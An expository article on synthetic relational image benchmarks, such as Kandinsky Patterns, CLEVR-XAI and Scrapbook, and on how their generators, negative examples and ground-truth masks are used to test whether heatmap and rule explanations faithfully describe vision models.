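# Synthetic relational benchmarks for evaluating explanation methods in vision models

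## Explanation methods for image models and why relations are used to test them

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label such as "cow". Today it is almost always a neural network. In visual question answering, the network answers a question about a picture, such as "How many red squares are left of the blue circle?" These networks learn from examples by adjusting millions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from reading the weights why a particular picture got a particular answer. An explanation method is a procedure that reports what in the input or the model led to a given output.

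Explanations of an image model's decisions are easy to produce but hard to check. One way to check them is to use a synthetic relational benchmark, a set of computer-generated pictures, usually of simple shapes, whose correct labels depend on the relations between the objects. The benchmark's makers wrote the rule behind every label, so they can compare an explanation with that rule.

### What explanation methods produce

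Most explanation methods for image models produce a heatmap, or attribution map, which gives each pixel or region a score for its contribution to the model's output. Methods compute this score, called relevance, in different ways.

The simplest method takes the gradient, which measures how much the class score would change if a pixel changed by a tiny amount. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a model with two inputs, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient explanation is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂). Integrated Gradients moves in small steps from a blank baseline image, often a black one, to the real picture, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies the result by the difference between picture and baseline. Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer, a coarse grid of learned features that keeps track of position, and weights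 each feature by how strongly the class score responds to it. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, in proportion to each neuron's activation times its connecting weight, so that the pixel scores add up to roughly the original output. Shapley values, which come from game theory, treat regions of the picture as players in a team and average the change in output when a region joins each possible combination of the others.

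Concept explanations use features larger than pixels, such as a handle, a stripe or a texture. NetDissect, an early method, searches a network for units whose activity coincides with the regions that annotators have marked as a given object, texture or colour. Rule explanations add conditions to the concepts. CoReX, a method of this type introduced in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations* (Finzel, Hilme and colleagues, 2024), extracts concepts from a network and then learns logical rules about them. For a picture that the network labels "teapot" and not "vase", it can state that the spout is right of the handle. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a large review of how researchers evaluate explanations, also lists explanations by example, such as the smallest change to the input that would flip the answer, and explanations in ordinary language.

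Other researchers study the model's internals directly to see which units respond to what and where information flows. *Investigating Relational Reasoning in VLMs* (2026) studies the internals of vision-language models, which process pictures and text together. It uses 5,424 generated images of two to five shapes each to examine the models' attention, the mechanism that lets them use information from one part of the input when processing another.

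### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what the model computed, and plausible if it convinces people, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew this distinction for language models, but their argument also applies to image models. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking explanations and so do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither user performance nor human ratings can measure faithfulness. People able to judge it would already understand the model and need no explanation.

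The opposite case is an explanation that looks absurd but may well describe the classifier correctly. *CAuSE* (2025) presents a method that writes explanations for classifiers of pictures and text. For one picture, the sensible reason for the answer was black clouds, but the method produced "yes because it is black and white". This is a poor reason for the answer, but it is useful because it suggests that the classifier was relying on the picture's lack of colour.

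Looking at a heatmap does not separate the two properties. Suppose the map for a "cow" photograph highlights the grass. Either the model used the grass, or it used the cow and the explanation method failed, and Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a person cannot confidently tell which. A map that highlights the cow is not much more reliable, because a faulty map of a faulty model can also highlight the cow. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, complain that many researchers nonetheless tune their methods until the maps look right to people. In their terms, this produces justifications, which are good reasons for a decision, rather than explanations, which are the actual reasons.

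### Why photographs supply no ground truth

Ideally, researchers would compare a heatmap with a ground-truth explanation, but none exists for photographs. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) note that if researchers knew what the model relied on, they would not need a method to estimate it.

An annotator can outline the cow in a photograph, but the outline records where the cow is, and the model may have relied on something else. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) shows the output of a recognition system for three photographs of cows. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the system returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow by the sea, it returned water, beach and seashore, but no animal. For a cow in another unusual setting, it returned "mammal" but not "cow". Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation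 of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, mention the reverse error, in which a model described a lush hilly landscape without animals as a herd of sheep.

Models that combine vision and language make the same mistakes. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) gives an example in which CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures to text, can recognise a water ouzel by the water around it. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested LLaVA-1.6-7B, a small and now fairly old open model, on pictures that contained contextual cues for an object but not the object itself. The model reported the missing object in 56 to 65 percent of cases. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) found that many decisions rest on both relevant and spurious concepts.

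A model that recognizes cows by the grass around them is using a shortcut, a simpler rule that gives the right answer on the training data without using what the task's designers intended. A faithful heatmap for this model highlights the grass, so it would fail a comparison with the cow's outline.

### Tests that do without ground truth

Researchers have proposed many substitutes. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that propose measures of explanation quality and sorted the measures into 41 groups. Few of these come with a threshold for what counts as good.

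A very common test deletes pixels. The tester ranks the pixels by relevance, replaces them with a neutral value, starting with the top-ranked ones, and tracks the class score. The faster the score falls, the better the heatmap is judged to be. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) scored more than 15 heatmap methods this way on over 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, and the ranking of the methods changed with the choice of replacement value. They show that this problem exists even for a linear model, where the best ranking can be worked out exactly. Setting pixel i to zero changes the output by wᵢxᵢ, so methods that multiply the gradient by the input, such as Integrated Gradients, score best. Adding random noise ξ to the pixel changes the output by wᵢξ, which doesn't depend on the pixel's own value, so the plain gradient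 scores best.

Deletion also creates pictures unlike any in the training data, so a falling score may reflect the strangeness of the picture rather than the loss of evidence. Hooker and colleagues tested this with a network that classified 76.68 percent of clean ImageNet pictures correctly. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels, the network's accuracy dropped to 0.5 percent. A new network trained on pictures with the same kind of damage reached 63.53 percent, so most of the useful information had survived in the remaining tenth of the pixels.

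Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR (remove and retrain). For each heatmap method, they took every training and test picture and replaced the pixels the method ranked highest with the average colour. They then trained five new networks from scratch and measured how far accuracy fell. Many popular methods did no better than a random ranking. Hooker and colleagues admit that the retrained networks are not the one the heatmaps were meant to explain, but they argue that a fall in accuracy still makes it very likely that the original network used the removed pixels.

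Later work casts doubt on that inference. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred the heatmaps before running the test. Blurring cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, probably because compact holes score better than scattered ones. When Song and colleagues erased half of each bird photograph without using any knowledge of the model, retrained accuracy was 71 percent for scattered random pixels and 28 percent for a single random rectangle. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) found that the shape of the removed region also gives away the class, so a grey hole with the outline of a heron is still good evidence of a heron.

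Adebayo and colleagues tested explanation methods by altering the model instead of the picture. They replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and recomputed the heatmap. If the heatmap hardly changes, it cannot reflect what the network learned. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals during the backward pass, did not. The Guided Backpropagation maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no trained model.

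Randomisation checks are useful for catching a bad method but unreliable for ranking the others. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that noise scores very well on them, because two unrelated noisy maps are about as dissimilar as maps can be. They also argue that a faithful map should sometimes stay much the same. If the lower layers of a network do not respond to the surface of a lake, no higher layer can, whether trained or random, so the map should still mark the lake as irrelevant. In their experiments, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did badly under randomisation but clearly beat the plain gradient in a deletion-type test.

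The remaining substitute is to check whether the heatmap falls within the annotator's outline of the labelled object. In the "pointing game", the single highest-scoring pixel must lie inside the object. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the overlap between the thresholded heatmap and the annotated region by their combined area. Arras and colleagues note that always pointing at the centre of the image already does well in the pointing game, and that IoU favours heatmaps that cover the whole object, although a model may need only part of it.

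Most importantly, this test assumes that the model used the object. *endoExplain* (2026) shows how that assumption can fail for classifiers of colonoscopy images. Of the heatmap methods tested on 1,000 images, Eigen-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, overlapped best with the lesions (mean IoU 0.269). Yet deleting the regions it marked raised the model's raw score for the class by 0.192 on average. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026), a study of heart ultrasound, separates three questions that overlap scores combine, namely whether the feature can be found in the image, whether the model uses it, and whether the heatmap points at it.

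### Why one generated object is not enough

Generated pictures avoid some of these problems. The background can be the same plain surface every time, so it holds no clue to the label. Researchers can remove an object by rendering the scene again without it, which leaves no grey hole. According to an online catalogue of evaluation methods maintained by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, comparing an explanation with human annotations tests its plausibility, while comparing it with a reason fixed by the data generation can test its faithfulness. The faithfulness test relies on the strong assumption that a model which answers correctly does so for the intended reason.

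A generated picture of a single object is still a weak test. A heatmap that covers the object will score well however it was produced, and on a plain background even an edge detector might score well. Arras and colleagues also argue that a classifier processes a picture in much the same way whatever the class, detecting all the features it has learned, and that only the last layer weighs those features for each label. Heatmaps for different labels on the same picture therefore tend to look alike, and the tester learns little about whether the method can pick out what matters.

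A test with a single object becomes more demanding when it asks which parts of the object matter. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) builds on FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds with exchangeable beaks, wings and other parts. It defines the importance of a part S as the change in the model's output when the researcher removes S and holds the rest fixed, g = f(x) − f(x∖S). This intervention measures the model's own behaviour, which makes it a better reference than the object's outline. But the class of a FunnyBird depends on which parts it has, and a heatmap can mark those parts one at a time.

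Questions about scenes with several objects are a harder test of explanation methods. The CLEVR-XAI benchmark, on which Arras and colleagues compared ten heatmap methods, contains 10,000 rendered scenes with three to ten objects at random positions, often close together or partly hidden. Which objects matter depends on the question. If someone asks what colour the small cylinder is and then what the large sphere is made of, the correct explanation moves from the cylinder to the sphere, although the image is unchanged. Guessing the centre of the image or detecting its edges cannot reproduce this change, because neither uses the question.

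### Position, counting and grouping

Even so, a model can answer a question about one object's colour just by finding the object that the question names. Finding one object is not enough for a relational task, because the answer depends on how objects relate to each other.

Position is the most common case. *GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, 2026) places coloured shapes on a grid and uses questions such as "Is there any red circle that is left of blue pentagon?" The red circle is the target, the object asked about. The blue pentagon is the anchor, which locates the target, and every other object in the scene is a distractor. A distractor may be another red circle on the wrong side of the pentagon, so that only its position distinguishes it from the target. A model that looks for red circles and ignores "left of" will mistake this distractor for the target.

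In counting tasks, the answer depends on several objects jointly. If three red squares lie left of the blue circle, the answer "three" depends on all of them and on the absence of a fourth. Belsare and colleagues also include comparisons of number, such as whether there are more red circles than blue pentagons. A grouping task might show six identical dots in a row, labeled "grouped" if they form two clusters of three and "not grouped" if they are evenly spaced. The two images differ only in the gaps between the dots.

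The basic worry about testing heatmaps on such tasks is short. A heatmap marks places. A relation holds between places.

If a model is asked whether an image contains a red circle to the left of a blue pentagon, swapping the two shapes changes the answer from yes to no, provided there is no other red circle. Yet an accurate heatmap marks the same two objects in both images. Finzel and colleagues' teapot example has the same problem. A heatmap can show that the spout and the handle mattered, but not that the spout had to be to the right.

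## How the images and labels are generated

A program called a generator produces each image in a synthetic benchmark, along with its label and a record of everything in the scene. The generator's design matters for testing explanations because it determines which rules a model could learn from the images. Suppose the label indicates whether there is a red square to the left of a blue circle. If a network can predict the label correctly without comparing positions, it may never learn "left of", and an explanation that includes "left of" would then misdescribe the network.

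### From a rule to an image

The rule must be in a form the generator can compute. Everyday words for position are vague, since what counts as "behind" depends on the viewpoint and the context. Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) found it difficult to generate questions that matched ordinary usage, so they defined position geometrically in *CLEVR*, the dataset of rendered three-dimensional scenes that CLEVR-XAI builds on. They project the camera's line of sight onto the ground, and one object is behind another if it lies further along that line. The definition can be simpler for flat shapes. The square is left of the circle if its centre has a smaller horizontal coordinate (x_square < x_circle).

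Next, the generator samples objects and their attributes. Each object in a CLEVR scene has one of three shapes, two sizes, two materials and eight colours, which makes 96 kinds of object. The generator then gives each object a random position and checks that the scene follows CLEVR's placement rules. No two objects may intersect, every object must be at least partly visible, and the centres of any two objects must be at least a small distance apart in the image, both horizontally and vertically. Without that margin, two objects could be so nearly level that moving one by a pixel would flip the label.

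The generator computes the label by applying the rule to its own list of objects and coordinates. Because it doesn't have to interpret the pixels, the label is correct as long as the image shows what the list contains. (In CLEVR, where the label is the answer to a question, each question comes with a small program that runs on the list.) Finally, the generator stores the list as a scene graph, with objects as the nodes and spatial relations as the edges. Johnson and colleagues point out that a question-answering system given the scene graph instead of the image would have "perfect sight". Researchers testing an explanation method use the scene graph to look up which object is the target, which is the anchor, and where they are.

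Purely random scenes rarely satisfy a narrow rule. If a scene has two objects, each with one of three shapes and one of three colours, only one scene in 81 will show a red square left of a blue circle. The benchmark's makers can generate many scenes and discard most of the negatives, or they can choose the label first and place the objects to fit it.

### Kandinsky Patterns

Müller and Holzinger (2019) formally described such images and rules in *Kandinsky Patterns*, intending them from the start for research on explanations. They chose the name after the painter Wassily Kandinsky, who taught at the Bauhaus, a school known for simple colours and forms. The idea came partly from watching pathologists. According to Holzinger, Kieseberg and Müller, pathologists interpret tissue as an arrangement of shapes and colours and then write down an explanation, the diagnosis.

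The formalism has four terms:

- A Kandinsky Figure is a square image containing 1 to n geometric objects, each with a shape, colour, size and position. The objects do not overlap or run over the border, and a person must be able to recognise them and tell them apart.
- A statement s(k) about a figure k is a function that returns 1 or 0, or a sentence in ordinary language that is either true or false of k.
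- A Kandinsky Pattern is the set of all possible figures for which a given statement is true, K_s = {k : s(k) = 1}.
- The ground truth of a pattern is the statement that defines it.

Two statements are equivalent if and only if they pick out the same set of figures. This gives a strict test for a verbal explanation, which is judged by the figures that fit it, regardless of wording. However, the test cannot distinguish between two procedures that always agree. If every figure has exactly four objects, "two objects are red" and "two objects are not red" define the same pattern, although a network might compute only one of them.

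Müller and Holzinger rank the concepts people use in such statements from simplest to most complex. The simplest are the attributes in the definition of a figure: shape, colour, size and position. Existence and number come next, including comparisons such as "more yellow objects than circles". Spatial concepts follow and describe arrangement, either absolute (in the upper part of the image) or relative (below, touching). Gestalt concepts are more complex, and are named after the school of psychology that studied how people see separate elements as a whole. They include proximity (objects close together appear as a group), similarity (objects that look alike appear as a group) and closure (people see a complete shape even where parts are missing). Domain concepts are the most complex and need outside knowledge, for example to recognise that a group of objects looks like a flower. Holzinger,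 Saranti and Mueller (2021), in *KANDINSKYPatterns*, add that people combine all of these with logical operators such as AND, OR and NOT.

#### A hypothesis that is too general and one that is too specific

The worked example in *Kandinsky Patterns* uses figures with four objects, each a circle, square or triangle in red, blue or yellow. According to the ground truth, the objects form two separate pairs. The objects in each pair have the same shape, but only one pair also shares a colour. For example, two red squares, a blue triangle and a yellow triangle fit this description.

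Someone who has seen a few such figures might propose h₁, "the figure has two pairs of objects with the same shape". This is true of every figure in the pattern, but also of two red squares with two blue triangles, which the ground truth excludes because the objects in each pair share a colour. So h₁ is too general, meaning that K_h₁ \ K_gt, the set of figures that fit h₁ but not the ground truth, is not empty.

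Another observer might propose h₂, "the figure consists of two triangles with different colours and two circles of the same colour". Every figure that fits h₂ belongs to the pattern, but h₂ leaves out the red squares with the blue and yellow triangles. Here K_gt \ K_h₂ is not empty, and the hypothesis is too specific. In general, the figures that refute a hypothesis h are those in

(K_h \ K_gt) ∪ (K_gt \ K_h),

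the figures on which hypothesis and truth disagree. Müller and Holzinger call them counterfactual figures. If there are none, h is equivalent to the ground truth.

If size and position are ignored and the two pairs must differ in shape, the sets are small enough to count. There are three ways to choose the two shapes. The two objects of each shape can have the same colour in three ways and different colours in three ways. So h₁ admits 3 × 6 × 6 = 108 combinations, the ground truth admits 3 × (3 × 3 + 3 × 3) = 54, and h₂ admits 3 × 3 = 9. Therefore 54 combinations refute h₁ and 45 refute h₂.

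The original sentence does not require the pairs to differ in shape. Two red circles, one blue circle and one yellow circle also form two pairs with the same shape, one matching in colour and one not. Müller and Holzinger remark that a sentence in ordinary language always needs context to be evaluated. A programmer who turns the sentence into a function has to decide whether the four circles satisfy it.

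#### The three challenges

Müller and Holzinger published three sets of figures as challenges. In the first, Objects and Shapes, small objects form big shapes. A big shape never contains small objects of the same shape. The big shape also limits the colours of the small objects: blue and red in a big square, yellow and red in a big triangle, yellow and blue in a big circle. Each figure in the second challenge, Nine Circles, has nine circles in a regular grid. The third, Blue and Yellow Circles, uses circles of equal size in those two colours. For the last two challenges, Müller and Holzinger show example figures but do not state the rule. Participants have to train a network that classifies the figures and then explain the pattern in ordinary language.

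Holzinger and colleagues consider the third challenge the hardest. They compare it to tasks in which people see a recognisable arrangement of small objects as a single form and would describe that form instead of listing the objects.

In each challenge, some of the figures outside the pattern are random and others are "almost true", meaning they satisfy a similar but wrong rule. The almost-true figures serve the same purpose as the two red squares with two blue triangles in the example above.

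### Two generators for position

Rabold, Deininger and colleagues (2019) built a simple position generator in *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts* to test LIME-Aleph, their method for explaining a classifier with logical rules about the parts of an image. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, with a plain red background and an invisible 8-by-8 grid. Each coloured square is 4 by 4 pixels and fills one cell. For a positive example, the generator puts a reference square in a random cell and then places the other squares where the relation allows. A square is "left of" another if its centre is further left, and "on" another if it is in the cell directly above.

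One of the concepts is a green square left of a blue square. Another is a tower, with a blue square at the bottom and a green and a cyan square stacked on it in either order. For each concept, Rabold and colleagues generated balanced sets of 7,000 training, 2,000 validation and 1,000 test images and trained a small network from scratch. The networks correctly classified 93.47 percent of the validation images for "left of" and 98.70 percent for the tower.

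The grid makes interventions easy, because exchanging the contents of two cells always gives another valid image and changes only the relations. But it limits variety. A positive image has the green square in any column to the left of the blue one, which allows 28 pairs of columns and 64 pairs of rows, or only 1,792 possible images. The training set needs more positive images than that, so images must repeat, and a positive test image drawn at random probably also appears in the training set. High accuracy on such a test is therefore weak evidence that the network learned the relation rather than memorising placements.

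*A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (Araújo, Maia and Pedrini, 2025) presents Scrapbook, a more elaborate generator for testing trained vision-language models. It uses either coloured shapes on a plain background or objects cut out of photographs and pasted onto other backgrounds. It is called Scrapbook because Araújo and colleagues deliberately do nothing to make the collages look natural.

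Scrapbook divides the image into nine regions, from top left to bottom right, which serve as absolute positions. It also has eight relative positions, such as "above" and "to the upper left". The generator chooses a target and an anchor (Araújo and colleagues call them the main object and the reference object) and a region for each. It places the target at random, with at least three quarters of it inside its region, and saves an image. Next it adds the anchor so that the chosen relation holds, and saves another image. It then adds more objects one at a time, saving an image after each. A new object goes in only if it fits without overlapping the others, and only the target may stand in the chosen relation to the anchor.

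Without this last condition, two objects could stand left of the circle, and "What colour is the object left of the circle?" would have two answers. Johnson and colleagues reject such questions as ill-posed. They also reject questions they call degenerate, such as "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" when the scene has only one cube, because a model can answer without finding the sphere.

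The two position generators differ most in whether they vary the images or the questions. Rabold and colleagues have thousands of images with one label each. The coloured-shape version of Scrapbook has only 162 images but 451,347 questions, about 2,800 per image, many of them paraphrases. The paraphrases help test whether a model's answer depends on phrasing, but a heatmap method has few images to explain. The small number of images also leaves gaps in the concepts covered. Araújo and colleagues want to establish that a model can recognise "red" before they ask about the red object left of the square, so they require questions about each concept both when it is present and when it is absent. In the coloured-shape version, only three colours and three shapes meet that requirement at the simplest level.

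### Generators for grouping

Coordinates are enough to define the label for a position rule, but the label for a grouping rule is harder to define because it depends on how people see the arrangement. *GestaltBench*, a 2026 benchmark for vision-language models, does not use the classic laws of grouping as its categories, because they overlap and vary from one account to another. It gives dots along a circular path as an example of separate elements that people see as a whole. If those dots are red and scattered blue dots surround them, closure and similarity both pick out the same group, and the image alone cannot show which of the two a model used.

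*Gestalt Vision* (Sha, Shindo and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of defining groups by creating them first, so each object's group is known from the start. Its generator then positions the objects to make the intended grouping unmistakable, for example by leaving wide gaps between clusters. The dataset covers the principles of proximity, similarity, closure, continuity (objects along a smooth line) and symmetry. Each principle has several base patterns, such as dots that outline a big triangle. The generator turns each pattern into many tasks by varying the number of groups, the number of objects per group, and the objects' colour, shape and size. A rule may combine grouping with attributes, as in "each group contains one red triangle".

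The 2025 dataset has 933 tasks, and an extended version by Sha, Kersting and Dhami has more than 3,000. By default, each task has three positive and three negative images for learning, and the same number for testing. On the original tasks, models' accuracy was mostly near 50 percent, which is chance level. On the extended set, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) ranged from 60 percent for symmetry to 77 percent for closure. A model that performs near chance is of little use for testing explanations, because its predictions cannot be based on the known rule.

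Even when a generator places objects in groups, the grouping can be ambiguous to an observer. In one set of tasks the objects form three circles, and the extended version varies the number of objects in each circle. GPT-5's F1 score, which combines the share of its "yes" answers that were right with the share of positives it found, was 0.00 for the sparsest circles and 1.00 for the densest. Each score rests on a handful of images, but Sha and colleagues give a plausible explanation, which is that a small number of objects can reasonably be grouped in several ways. A generator that sets the minimum number of objects per circle too low will produce labels that people would dispute. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) instead reuses data from human observers for its tests of closure and similarity, so it can compare a model's grouping directly with people's.

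### Why the negative examples decide what is tested

Take the rule "red square left of blue circle" again, and let half of the images be positive. Consider a model that ignores position and answers "yes" whenever both objects are present. It gets every positive right, and it makes mistakes only on negatives that contain both objects. If these make up a share q of the negatives, its accuracy is

½ × 1 + ½ × (1 − q) = 1 − q/2.

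Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of positives and negatives, and a model checks only whether both objects are present. If 20 percent of the negatives contain both objects, the model scores 90 percent without having learned anything about "left of". If every negative is a positive with the two objects swapped, the model scores 50 percent, which is chance. The rule and the positive images are the same in both cases.

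The almost-true figures are needed because random negatives tend to be far too easy. In the Kandinsky example with four objects, suppose that the negatives are random figures, with every shape and colour equally likely, and that the two pairs must again differ in shape. Only about 14 percent of these negatives (10 in 73) satisfy the over-general hypothesis h₁. A network that had learned h₁ and nothing about colour would score about 93 percent on a balanced test, but a faithful explanation of it would not match the ground truth.

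Several benchmarks outside the study of explanations use the same remedy, known as minimal or contrastive pairs. For *Rel3D* (2020), crowd workers arranged 3D objects so that a relation held, then moved them as little as possible to break it. *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science* (2025) uses photographs, often with a mirrored copy as the opposite case, and pairs of captions such as "a chair to the left of a table" and "a table to the left of a chair". Without such pairs, a model can score well by relying on which relation usually goes with which nouns.

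A benchmark can also change the question and keep the image fixed. *GUI-Primitives* (2026), which tests whether models can find the correct element on a computer screen, keeps the same screenshot and anchor but changes "left" to "right", which makes the other candidate the correct target. It scores the two questions as a pair. A model that always picks the most central or conspicuous element gains a point on one question and loses a point on the other, so it scores zero for the pair.

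#### What swapping leaves open

A model that checks only whether the objects are present will fail on swapped negatives, but a model can still do well without comparing the two objects. It could ignore the blue circle and answer "yes" whenever the red square is in the left half of the image. Suppose the two horizontal positions are uniformly random and independent. In a positive image the square is to the left of the circle, so it falls in the left half unless both objects are in the right half, which happens a quarter of the time. By the same reasoning, the square falls in the right half in three quarters of the negatives, so the shortcut is 75 percent accurate overall.

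No choice of positions removes this clue completely. On average, the square is left of the circle in the positives and right of it in the swapped negatives, so at least one object's average position must differ between the two sets, and that object's position gives some information about the label. The makers can weaken the clue by placing the two objects close together, anywhere in the image. If the objects are always a tenth of the image's width apart, the shortcut's score falls to about 56 percent.

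Some CLEVR questions about "in front of" can be answered correctly by just looking in the front half of the image. The systems that Johnson and colleagues tested in 2016 seem to have used this shortcut. When such questions were left out, the best system did significantly worse on questions about an object's attributes. On questions about number or existence, no system did better than baselines that never received the image.

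Grouping tasks need two kinds of negatives because the rule has two parts, one about grouping and one about attributes. In the extended *Gestalt Vision*, some negatives keep the colours, shapes, sizes and number of objects of the positives but scatter the objects at random, which destroys the grouping. Others keep the grouping but break the rule about attributes. Neither part alone then determines the label. The proportions still matter, since Sha and colleagues guarantee only that at least one negative has scattered objects. In a test with three positives and three negatives, a model that uses only attributes would get five of the six images right if just one negative were scattered. Sha and colleagues acknowledge that some shortcuts based on attributes may remain.

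Scrapbook groups its negative questions by type. For relative position, there are three groups. In the first, both objects are present but in a different relation from the one in the question. In the second, the target is missing. In the third, the anchor is missing, and the expected answer is that the question makes no sense. A model that checks only for presence would do well on the second group and fail the first, and an average over all the questions would partly hide that failure.

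### Other controls

Balancing the labels is the most basic control. For each family of similarly worded questions, CLEVR discarded questions until the answers were roughly equally common. It then checked for leftover clues with a network that received the question but no image. The network scored about 12.5 percent on colour questions, which is chance for eight colours. It scored 60 percent on existence questions, where chance is 50 percent, perhaps because longer descriptions such as "large red cube" fit fewer objects, so the answer is more often "no". It scored 42 percent on counting questions, whose answers could only be made closer to equally common, because a scene with few objects cannot have large counts.

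Size and colour should vary independently of the label, or a network may use them instead of the relation. In Scrapbook, each attribute can be set to be the same for all objects, different for all objects, or random. Making all objects the same colour rules out colour as a clue but also makes the scenes less varied. Random attributes keep the variety, but in a small dataset they can correlate with the label by chance.

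Counting tasks need more care because number is tied to other quantities. The SynDot images in *Counting Circuits* (2026) contain one to ten black dots on white, each with a radius of 4 pixels. Ten dots have ten times as much black as one, so a network could infer the number from the total darkness of the image without separating the dots. Fixing the total area, which is the usual control, makes it possible to infer the number from the size of a single dot instead, because N dots sharing a total area T each have area T/N. A generator therefore has to vary these quantities across conditions so that no single one always tracks the number. *NumerosityVLM* (2026) does this with six controlled conditions and up to 100 objects per image. For each image, it records the objects' individual areas, their total area, how sparsely they are spread, and the area of their convex hull, the outline that a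 rubber band around all the objects would make. A tester can then check whether a model's answers follow the number or one of these other quantities.

The last control is to test the model on combinations of attributes that it never saw in training. Johnson and colleagues trained systems on scenes in which cubes were always grey, blue, brown or yellow and cylinders always red, green, purple or cyan, then tested them on scenes with the two sets of colours exchanged. Their best system's accuracy on questions about the colour of cubes and cylinders fell from 85 to 51 percent, so it had partly been inferring colour from shape. Accuracy on questions about material, which the exchange did not affect, fell only from 90 to 81 percent. Reserving some pairs of cells for the test would likewise help with the 8-by-8 grid. Holzinger and colleagues wrote in 2021 that systematic splits of this kind had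 yet to be built for Kandinsky Patterns.

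## Deciding which objects a correct explanation should name

Even if a network uses exactly the intended rule, the tester must still decide which pixels belong in the ground-truth mask, which marks where a correct heatmap should assign relevance. If the question is what colour the cube left of the ball is, the mask could contain only the cube, both the cube and the ball, or every object that someone would have to check before answering. For CLEVR-XAI, Arras and colleagues built several masks for each complex question instead of choosing one.

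### Running a question as a program

CLEVR-XAI has two sets of questions about its scenes. The 39,761 simple questions, about four per scene, each ask for an attribute of one object, as in "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The 100,000 complex questions, ten per scene, are of the same types as those in the original CLEVR. About 36 percent ask for an attribute, 24 percent ask for a count, 18 percent compare the attributes of two objects, 13 percent ask whether something exists, and 9 percent compare two counts.

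To find each object's pixels, Arras and colleagues rendered every scene a second time with the lights off and a different flat colour for each object. To find out which objects matter, they used the small program that CLEVR stores with each question. Johnson and colleagues built these programs from a few basic functions:

- *Scene* returns all the objects in the image.
- *Filter* takes a set of objects and keeps those with a given size, colour, material or shape.
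- *Unique* takes a set that should contain exactly one object and returns that object. If the set has any other size, the question is ill-posed.
- *Relate* takes one object and a direction, and returns every object on that side of it.
- *Count* returns the size of a set, *exist* returns "yes" if the set is not empty, and *query* returns an attribute of one object.

The programs for the complex questions have between 2 and 24 steps, with an average of 11. Some have two branches joined by an "and", an "or" or a comparison.

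Most of the steps return objects, and Arras and colleagues built their masks from these intermediate results:

- **Single Object** contains the one object that the question asks about. It exists only for the simple questions.
- **Unique** contains every object returned by a *unique* step.
- **Unique First-non-empty** adds one more set to Unique. Starting from the answer, it goes backwards through the program and takes the first set that has anything in it. If the program has two branches, it does this in each.
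- **Union** contains every object returned by any step after *scene*.
- **All Objects** contains everything in the scene, whatever the question.

### One scene, four masks

Take one of the complex questions, slightly shortened: "What material is the large object left of the big purple metal ball?" Suppose the scene has six objects. From left to right, they are (A) a small red rubber cylinder, (B) a large green metal cube, (C) a small grey metal ball, (D) the big purple metal ball, (E) a large blue rubber cube and (F) a small purple rubber cylinder. The program runs like this:

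1. *Scene* returns A to F.
2. *Filter* for large objects returns B, D and E.
3. *Filter* for purple, then metal, then ball returns D each time.
4. *Unique* returns D, the anchor.
5. *Relate* left returns A, B and C.
6. *Filter* for large objects returns B.
7. *Unique* returns B, the target.
8. *Query* material returns "metal".

Single Object does not apply, because the question contains a relation. The table shows the other four masks for this question and for two more questions about the same scene.

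| Mask | What material is the large object left of D? (metal) | How many small objects are left of D? (two) | Is there a blue object left of D? (no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | B, D | D | D |
| Unique First-non-empty | B, D | A, C, D | A, B, C, D |
| Union | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, C, D, E |
| All Objects | A to F | A to F | A to F |

For the question about material, Unique gives the target and the anchor, as most people would expect. Union is harder to defend. It includes the blue cube, which is on the wrong side of the ball, only because the program filters for large objects before purple ones. If the program filtered by colour first, the mask would include the purple cylinder instead of the blue cube. The two programs give the same answer for every possible scene, so the difference between the masks does not come from the rule.

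For the complex questions, the Unique mask contains 2.0 objects on average, Unique First-non-empty 2.5, and Union 4.8, out of 6.5 in the scene. A heatmap's score therefore depends on which mask is used. For LRP, the share of relevance inside the mask was 0.82 with Unique and 0.91 with Union.

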